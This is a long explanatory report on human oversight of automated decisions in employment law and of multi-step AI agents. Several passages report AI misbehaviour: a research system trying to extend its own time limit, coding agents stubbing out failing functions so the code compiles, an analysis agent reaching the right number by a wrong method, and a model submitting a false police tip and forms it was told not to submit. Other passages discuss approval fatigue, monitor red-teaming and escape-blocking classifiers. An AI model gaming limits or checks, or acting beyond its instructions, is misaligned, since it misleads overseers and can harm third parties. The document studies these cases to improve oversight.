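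Regulators do use the rule against companies that leave out even a token human check. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. When they flagged a suspected fraud or a low rating, they automatically deactivated the driver's account, which stopped his income from the platform. Persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

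Toby Sterling of Reuters reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber plans to appeal and maintains that its policies include human reviews. But a person who reviews a case only after the driver has been deactivated is not in the loop, and the driver earns nothing on the platform until she gets to his case.

Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed took the company to court, and Uber replied that its staff had taken part in the decisions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that this involvement was not much more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, Amsterdam judges found that software had deducted money from drivers' earnings without any human involvement.

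The share of outputs a reviewer confirms is poor evidence of whether her check was real or symbolic. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer confirms 98 recommendations out of 100, and one who never opens a file confirms all 100. Courts would learn much more from how much time the reviewer had, which records she opened and how many planted errors she caught.

Another way around Article 22 is to divide the work between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. When an applicant challenged her score, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on the score. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, Article 22 might not have bound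 either company. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier that scores job applicants, if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score.

### How much a person has to do

Lawmakers can also close the loophole by defining what counts as human involvement. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

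Whether a person is meaningfully involved can differ from one candidate to the next. The hiring manager in the ICO's bad example only glanced at the red scores, so she may be meaningfully involved in her decisions on green candidates but not in those on red ones.

The same Act relaxed the rule. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person affected, let them put their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Some of the protection in British law therefore now depends on people asking a human to intervene after the decision, rather than on having a human in the loop. This works poorly for applicants whose employers don't realise they are automating decisions, as many employers in the ICO's evidence did not.

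The British Act doesn't list what a reviewer must know. The European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 go slightly further and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

California's privacy regulator has written the most exact definition. Its rules on automated decision-making cover hiring, the allocation of work, pay, promotion and dismissal, and businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. A person counts as involved only if she meets three conditions:

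- She knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision.
- She analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If she meets all three, the technology falls outside these rules. If she doesn't, the business must give people notice and, on request, information about how it used the technology. Employers therefore have a reason to make the check real, or at least to claim it is.

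The first and last conditions resemble what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The list has no time requirement, but a reviewer with 58 seconds can hardly analyse the score together with other relevant information. A strict regulator could therefore treat a rushed check as no involvement.

### The AI Act: knowing the system

The main duties in the EU's AI Act depend instead on what the system is for, so an employer can't escape them by having someone confirm each output. AI that companies use to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers generally counts as high-risk, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban.

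Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that sorts holiday requests may need less oversight than one that recommends dismissals.

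Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this clause as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But awareness is a modest goal, since a reviewer can't tell from a general warning which outputs are wrong.

*Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, sets out the employer's duties as a deployer. The employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

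The two articles are more specific about the overseer's power than about her knowledge. The understanding that Article 14 calls for concerns only the AI system, and Article 26 doesn't specify what she should be competent in. An HR manager could pass a course on the scoring software, know its error rates and have full authority to cancel dismissals, but know nothing about the complaints line. The text doesn't make clear whether she would have "the necessary competence", though a court could well decide that nobody can oversee performance scores without knowing how the work differs between teams.

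The division of labour between developer and deployer adds to the problem. The developer has to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system, including the ones the employer will carry out, but it has probably never seen the call centre. The employer remains free to organise its staff, so it can add a weekly list of transfers to the developer's measures, though Article 26 doesn't require it to.

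An employer that controls the data going into the system must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This less noticed duty may bring in more knowledge of the work. A company that compares complaints staff with order-takers arguably fails this test, but to see that, someone has to know that complaints calls take longer.

For one type of system, remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition in a crowd), the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The false arrest in Detroit began with this kind of match. The requirement doesn't apply to dismissals, and lawmakers may waive it for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

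The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before subjecting them to a high-risk system, but it gives workers no veto. People who suffer an adverse decision based on the system's output can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations*. Neither provision protects an overseer whose employer dislikes her overrides.

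Most of this is not yet in force. Employers were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in several fields, including employment (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas). The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

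Some tools may stay exempt for longer. If a developer lawfully put the first copy of a hiring tool on the market before the cut-off date, others can keep selling and using the same model without new duties until its design changes significantly. An employer could in principle buy such a tool in 2029 and still be exempt. Workplace software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives developers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

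The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Article 4 had required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. They must now take measures to help staff develop this literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers considered the old duty unsuitable for some companies and too burdensome for small ones.

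This seems a smaller loss than it may appear, because the trial in Pakistan suggests that a general AI course does not guarantee good oversight. The new Article 4 still tells companies to consider the context in which staff will use the AI and the people it will affect. This is one of the few places where the Act connects training with the work itself.

### The Platform Work Directive: protection for overseers

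The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies specifically to people who work through an app, such as drivers, couriers and cleaners. It covers systems that take or support decisions significantly affecting these people, so a platform can't avoid the rules by having an employee click "confirm". Its rules on automated management also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

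A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account. The platform has to employ enough people to oversee its systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They are also protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The AI Act has no such clause, though one could reassure overseers who are reluctant to disagree, as some of the screeners in Allegheny County were.

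Proving that an employer punished an overseer may be hard. If she gets the worst shifts after overriding 30 suspensions in a month, the platform can say that somebody had to work those shifts. The protection would be more useful if platforms also recorded each override and whether it proved right, because overseers could then show that they had done their jobs well.

The directive also requires oversight beyond single decisions. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate with workers' representatives how its systems' decisions affect people. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. This is the systemic layer in Gaube and colleagues' framework, and here people who know the work take part in it.

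Another clause lets workers give the platform context about their case. They can ask for an explanation of a decision and discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons" behind it with a contact person, who must also have competence and authority. They can then request a review. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation, according to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024).

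The directive makes some of this human contact necessary, because it bars platforms from using their systems to infer a worker's state of health or to process private conversations. If a courier delivers more slowly for a month because she is recovering from an operation, the platform must not use its software to infer the reason. For the platform to take her recovery into account, she has to tell a person.

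The clause on suspensions requires a human to make the decision but doesn't specify how thoroughly they must consider it. A platform could staff its oversight team well and still give the person who signs suspensions only a few seconds for each. The duty to employ enough people makes that harder to defend, and national lawmakers could close the gap entirely by stating what this person has to examine.

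Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, the Hungarian news site 444 reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. In late November, Germany was among eight member states that had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's statement on gig work, *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court.

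Until Germany incorporates the directive into national law, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private company, because directives bind governments. She can still rely on the GDPR, but its protection against automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing.

### German works councils

German employees in ordinary jobs may have a stronger instrument in the works council, a body much older than AI that the employees of a workplace elect to represent them. The AI Act leaves duties to inform and consult workers in place (Recital 92, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition). It also allows member states and collective agreements to protect workers further (Article 2(11), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

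Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this requirement to any technology capable of such monitoring, so it would cover the call centre's scoring software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

The council could therefore negotiate how the company uses the scores before anyone receives one. It might insist that the company disregard scores from the months after a transfer. Employees bring the council their complaints, so it would probably know that transfers matter, and it could make this demand without seeing individual files.

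The employer must also consult the council before every dismissal and give the reasons for it. This lets the council add context from the workforce before the employer decides. If the manager overlooks the transfer, for example, the council can mention it while the employee still has his job. A dismissal without this consultation is void. The employer can still dismiss the employee if the council objects, but the objection can strengthen his position in court.

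Council members don't have to understand AI themselves. Since 2021, when a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one. The employer pays for the expert. This pairs people who know the work with someone who knows the technology, much as the pump manufacturer did with its technicians and analysts. Council members also have special protection against dismissal, which makes it easier for them to object.

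The main limitation is coverage. Most private-sector employees in Germany have no works council, and where one exists, its members answer to the employees. A council is well placed to notice an unfair performance score, but it is not elected to protect the callers on the complaints line.

### Four kinds of American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of these European rules, and its legislatures have mostly worked sector by sector. Some bills require "oversight," while others require "meaningful review" or a human "final" decision-maker. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts these bills into four types.

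| Type | Example | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Virginia HB 1642 | Takes some part in critical criminal justice decisions | Became law in 2025 |
| Worker in command | Right to Override Act (federal) | Overrides clinical software in the patient's interest | Proposed in 2025 |
| Independent worker evaluation | California SB 947 | Checks the evidence before a dismissal or disciplinary measure | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
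| Protected tasks | Texas SB 815 | Decides on denials of health benefits without an algorithm | Became law in 2025 |

Simple review leaves the most room for rubber-stamping. Khan warns that even a cursory look can become "an escape clause". Under some bills, such a look is enough to free a business from disclosing that AI helped write a healthcare document. A patient may then know less about how the document was written than if nobody had reviewed it.

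Worker-in-command bills would give the reviewer real power to override the system. Unions and professional associations support them, arguing that frontline workers' instincts go beyond the system's data. The experiments on overrides suggest some caution, but a right to override at least lets a nurse use what she knows. The proposed federal law would let her override the system when, in her professional judgement, that is in the patient's interest.

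Khan described two Californian proposals in August 2026. AB 2575 would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, and SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version of SB 1011 would also have banned performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. Most laws ignore this pressure, but an employer who measures a reviewer by files per hour weakens her authority even if her job description stays the same.

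Protected tasks avoid the problem of supervision by keeping AI out of the decision. Khan's other example is an Illinois bill, SB 3702, which lists nursing assessments, care plans and triage among the tasks that AI may not perform. The drawback is that people lose out wherever the AI would have decided better. The Texas law limits this loss because it concerns denials. If an insurer can still automate approvals, the algorithm can speed them up, and only the decisions that hurt patients need a person.

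### California's SB 947

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is the American law that comes closest to covering the dismissal at the call centre. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, because he considered it overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the new bill's sponsor described it as the first law of its kind in the country. It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

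When Khan wrote about the bill in August, it also covered hiring and promotion, and it required the reviewer to compile her own evidence about the worker. The text that Newsom signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers only discipline and dismissal and omits the evidence requirement. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

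The reviewer can corroborate the system's output with supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, samples of work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. These are good sources of case and workforce context, and a supervisor's evaluation would very likely mention the transfer. But the law also allows the reviewer to use the same data the system used to produce its output. The call logs do show unusually long calls, so a manager who checks the score of 31 only against them will confirm it. This is the law's most serious defect, because an employer can meet the requirement without learning anything new.

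If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it, the law bars the employer from using it for the decision. The word "incomplete" matters because the score of 31 correctly reflects the data but omits the transfer. A manager who knows about the transfer can therefore stop the company from relying on the score, though the company could still dismiss the employee for other reasons.

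The law doesn't define "primarily", so the call centre could say that the score was one factor among several and skip the check. But once someone has shown in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That should discourage the excuse, because a company with no evidence besides the score in its files will find it hard to prove that it relied primarily on something else.

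The penalty is low, at $500 per violation, but a review also costs little. If an hour of the manager's time costs $50, a nine-minute review costs $7.50. Skipping it would save money only if the chance of paying the penalty were below 1.5%, without counting legal costs. Whether the actual chance is higher will depend on the authorities. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier drafts let workers sue for damages and also covered account deactivation. The final version gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

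Employees will at least know there is something to complain about, because the employer must notify them in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. They can then ask for a description of their own data. That description could show the employee on the complaints line that the software had no record of his transfer, but only after the company had decided to dismiss him.

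SB 947 sets no standard for the reviewer's training, competence or time. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights or help to enforce the law, and a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a score might argue that this protects her. Her protection would be more certain if the law named reviewers, as the Platform Work Directive does. A union contract can waive the whole law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

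### Competence in what?

Set side by side, these rules differ more in what the overseer may change than in what she must know about the work.

| Rule | When a person must take part | What she must know | What she may change | Protection if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In serious decisions, with exceptions | Nothing specific in the text | The decision, according to the guidelines | None |
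| UK Act of 2025 | During the decision or, on request, afterwards | Nothing specific | The decision, if her part is to be meaningful | None |
| California's privacy rules | Never, but the rules don't apply if she does | How to interpret the output | The decision | None |
| EU AI Act | In overseeing high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The system's capacities and limits, plus unspecified "competence" | Any output, and she can stop the system | None |
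| Platform Work Directive | In suspensions, terminations and similar decisions | Unspecified "competence" | Automated decisions | Yes |
| German works council law | Before monitoring technology and before each dismissal | Nothing, but an AI expert can help the council | The terms on which the employer uses the technology | Yes |
| California SB 947 | When an employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Nothing specific | Whether the employer may use the output | Not expressly |

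None of these laws expressly requires an overseer to know the field or how the staff work. Technical knowledge gets the most attention, especially in the AI Act. Regulators and courts could interpret "competence" to include domain knowledge. They might do so readily in medicine, where licences and professional standards already show what a competent person knows, but no licence covers knowledge of how a complaints line works.

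The law brings in workers' knowledge mostly through procedures. A German employer hears the works council, a platform evaluates its systems together with workers' representatives, and a Californian reviewer may read a supervisor's evaluation. A Washington State bill, SB 5956, which Khan places in the same category as SB 947, would go further by barring schools from disciplining a student on the basis of an algorithm's prediction or score without an independent human investigation that considers the context.

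Lawmakers have a reasonable excuse for leaving competence vague. The AI Act covers border control, exam marking and warehouse shifts, and no single list of required knowledge would suit them all. A detailed list would also encourage companies to buy every reviewer a certificate that showed little more than that she had attended a course.

Procedures are easier to enforce than a requirement to understand the work, because they leave evidence. An inspector can't easily tell from a file whether an HR manager understood the work, but can see whether she consulted a source outside the system before she confirmed a dismissal. California could have required an outside source by deleting the few words in SB 947 that let a reviewer check the output against the system's own data.

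## Overseeing AI agents that act in many steps

Most of these rules fit a system that produces one output at a time, such as a score that a manager can confirm or reject. An AI agent works in many steps, and its result can look fine even if one step went wrong, so a reviewer has to judge what the agent did as well as what it produced.

Suppose the call centre replaces its scoring software with an agent and tells it to prepare warning letters for the ten weakest performers of the quarter. The agent finds the call logs, chooses which months to count, puts all the teams into one table, ranks the employees, drafts the letters and books the meetings. The HR manager receives ten well-written letters, but she can't tell from them that the agent compared staff on the complaints line with staff who take orders. The old software made this mistake every time, so the company could have fixed it once,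 but the agent may choose a different comparison next quarter.

### From a goal to a course of action

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe an agent as a language model combined with an action layer. The model interprets the goal and makes a plan, and the action layer carries it out by opening files, running code or using websites. A person who uses an agent therefore hands over both the task and the discretion to decide how to do it.

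Some researchers call the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. An agent can misread the goal, make a wrong assumption or lose information between steps. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating scientific research and limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

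Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 67% of the time. Real agents correct some of their own mistakes, so this figure is only a rough guide.

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight of an agent has four components: *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it fails, *observation* of its steps, *control* over what it may do, and timely *intervention* when something goes wrong. These overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for any overseer, but Passi and Singh stress that intervention depends on the other three. They found that developers mostly provide ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. As a result, the HR manager might be able to pause the agent but have no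 way of knowing when to do so.

She could oversee the agent at three different times:

| Practice | When | At the call centre | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Before the agent starts | She tells it to compare complaints staff only with each other | She has to foresee the mistake |
| Real-time monitoring | While it works | She looks at the comparison groups before it ranks anyone | It works faster than she can read |
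| Post-hoc auditing | After it finishes | She traces a letter back to the calls behind it | The record is long, and the letter may already have gone out |

Auditing is the most common of these and can take longer than expected. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

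### The right number from the wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The standard method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those results. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range the scientists had set as correct.

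The team reviewed how the agent had reached its result and found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, Ryo, called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 units when the light comes on. The average is 5. An agent that used only the third fly would also report 5, but one that used only the fifth would report 8.

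Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo first looked at a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label in a video of flies by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, so finding the mistake takes technical knowledge as well as knowledge of flies.

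These scientists were unusually well placed to find errors, because testing agents was their job and they had set the correct answers in advance. An ordinary user might have seen only the tidy file. The scientists also examined the agents' work after each run, so the study doesn't show that anyone can catch such errors while an agent is working.

The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. The agent had to make more of its own assumptions when it was given few instructions, but the scientists feared that writing very detailed ones meant doing the interesting part themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, though the detailed ones cost more to run. Employers face the same choice, since a manager who has to spell out every step saves little by delegating the task.

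### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask their user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users must then oversee the agent on top of doing their own work. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

The developers' own figures suggest that this is common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so planted errors provide a better test of oversight.

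Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. The published totals imply these results:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
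|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers' catches to the classifier's would have raised the total from 937 commands to only 943. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it run longer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when a mistake could delete their own files. But Anthropic found that 62% of real users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

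The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Some were probably matters of taste, but the rejections suggest that people do use their judgement when asked about the work itself. A user can tell from a plan whether the agent has understood what she wants, but not whether it will follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

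### Checking 49,000 lines a day

Some agents produce more work than anyone could read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised such a project. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun. He used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

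That is about 49,000 lines a day. To read them all in eight-hour days, he would have had to get through about 100 lines a minute, and the new code was longer than the old. So he put most of his effort into other checks:

- **Design decisions.** He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate typical pieces of code, and read through the resulting guide.
- **A trial.** The agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files before they started on the rest.
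- **The process.** He read the agents' output as they worked, and when he saw a recurring fault, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he wanted the code to compile, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.
- **The reviewers.** Two other copies of Claude examined each change and tried to find faults in it. Sumner checked that they were catching real differences between the old code and the new.
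- **Tests.** Bun had more than 60,000 automated tests, and the new version had to pass all of them. He made sure that the tests were actually running.
- **Samples.** He compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, though he doesn't say how much.

The rewrite still broke at least 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, the agents translated a line of code almost word for word, but Rust leaves out that kind of line when it builds the finished program. As a result, a feature worked in the developers' version and failed in the one users received.

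Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be enough to check a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. The 19 failures support his doubt, because tests only cover what somebody thought to test. But many of the old bugs were memory errors, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them. Both men have an interest in the matter, since Kelley's language lost a prominent user and Sumner's employer sells the model that did the work.

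The method also depended on conditions that few workplaces meet. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and the old program provided an exact standard for the new one. The call centre has no equivalent standard for a fair warning letter, so it would have to decide what counts as fair before it could test anything.

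### What AI companies mean by human oversight

AI companies also cite human oversight when they argue that a system is safe to release. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", because the agent asks before it takes consequential actions. Passi and Singh quote this as an example of a developer treating the user as the safety mechanism. Approval fatigue makes this argument for safety weak, at least where the agent asks often.

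Developers' risk reports deal with a different danger, that the model itself might act harmfully. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses the risk that a model could tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

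To rule this out, a developer has to know whether its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Researchers test this by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to defeat the monitoring. Three days after publishing the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. When a company says it has tested its oversight, it is therefore worth checking which part it tested.

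People do little of this monitoring directly. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models did. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Reviewing those at one minute each would have taken one person, working 2,000 hours a year, about 77 years. People mostly design the search and deal with what it finds. Similarly, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

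An HR manager checking whether a decision is right for one employee needs to know how the call centre works. A safety researcher is checking whether a model behaves dangerously anywhere, perhaps while hiding what it is doing, so he needs to know how models fail and how they could affect the company's systems. His finding that the risk of sabotage is very low doesn't show whether the call centre's agent compares the right employees, so an employer can't cite a developer's safety report as evidence that its own reviews work.

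### The false police tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, though nobody had asked it for one. It was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions." Anthropic thinks the model was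 producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. This was a failure of steering, because whoever wrote the instructions hadn't foreseen that an ordinary form could matter so much.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The company stopped the automated testing only after discovering the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. If a process like this made one such mistake a week, it would make about ten in 72 days.

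The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam and investigators never received it. If they had received it, they could not have known to discard it, and by late September a detective might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company considers their real-world impact minimal, and it has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In another case, the same model was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several because it wrongly predicted one more confirmation page. Better instructions alone would not have prevented this, because the error was about how the website worked.

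### Fewer approvals, narrower permissions and AI reviewers

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people to approve only the steps they can't undo. The call centre's agent could read logs and draft letters freely but need the HR manager's approval to send them. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets Claude write all his code without approving each step. When Claude reviews other people's changes, however, he checks its comments himself. He makes an exception for work that affects other teams, and he needs to know something about those teams to recognise such work.

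Reversible steps can matter too. The agent in the fly experiment did nothing dangerous or permanent when it picked one fly, and the call centre's agent could redo its ranking in seconds. In both cases, though, the choice of method determined the result. The HR manager should therefore also approve the comparison groups before the agent ranks anyone.

A second reply is to limit what the agent can do, for example by confining it to a restricted working area, which developers call a *sandbox*. An agent without access to email can't send a bad email, however badly it misreads its instructions. Passi and Singh also want employers to decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, order it to repeat its work or contest a result, and to give those people enough time to do so.

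The third reply is to have another AI system approve the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. A second agent reviews the other 720 and rejects 7. The first agent finds a safer way to proceed in 4 of those cases and asks the user about the other 3.

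Without the second agent, the user would have received 720 requests, which would have taken four hours at 20 seconds each. Now she can take ten minutes over each of the remaining 3 and finish in half an hour. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer and not an extra permission for the agent, but the user is no longer in the loop for the other 717 actions.

AI reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. An early version of Anthropic's classifier missed about 9 of 52 real cases (17%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Those rates give a *d′* of about 3.6, compared with 1.90 for the human reviewer in the earlier example. Anthropic still advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for high-stakes systems.

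In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When a user asks an agent to "clean up" her work, she knows whether she wants it to delete the copies that her colleagues use, but the classifier has to guess. This is a good argument for dividing the work so that an AI reviewer looks for dangerous commands and the user answers questions about what she wants.

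AI reviewers may also miss the same errors as the agent they check. Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. He gave them only the code changes, not the writer's reasoning, which should have made them more independent, but they still missed some errors. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

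None of these replies removes the need for somebody to know what a good result is. A sandbox would not have stopped the agent from using a single fly, and neither would a reviewer that looks only for dangerous commands. An AI reviewer could have caught the mistake if somebody had told it that each fly counts separately. That person would have needed the same knowledge as Ryo and would have had to supply it before the agent started.

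The HR manager can do something similar before she reads any letters. She could pick five employees whose work that quarter she knows well, including one who moved to the complaints line, and check where the agent ranked them. If a good employee dropped to the bottom in the month he moved, the comparison is probably wrong. This takes a few minutes, but it only finds the kinds of mistakes she already knows about. To find others, she would also have to trace a few randomly chosen letters back to the original calls.

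## How overseers lose the skills they need

The HR manager can test the agent on five employees only because she already knows how good they are. She learned this over years of listening to calls and writing appraisals. If the agent takes over both tasks, her knowledge will gradually go out of date, and her successor may never acquire it.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Her argument comes down to five claims:

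1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, such as taking over when something goes wrong.
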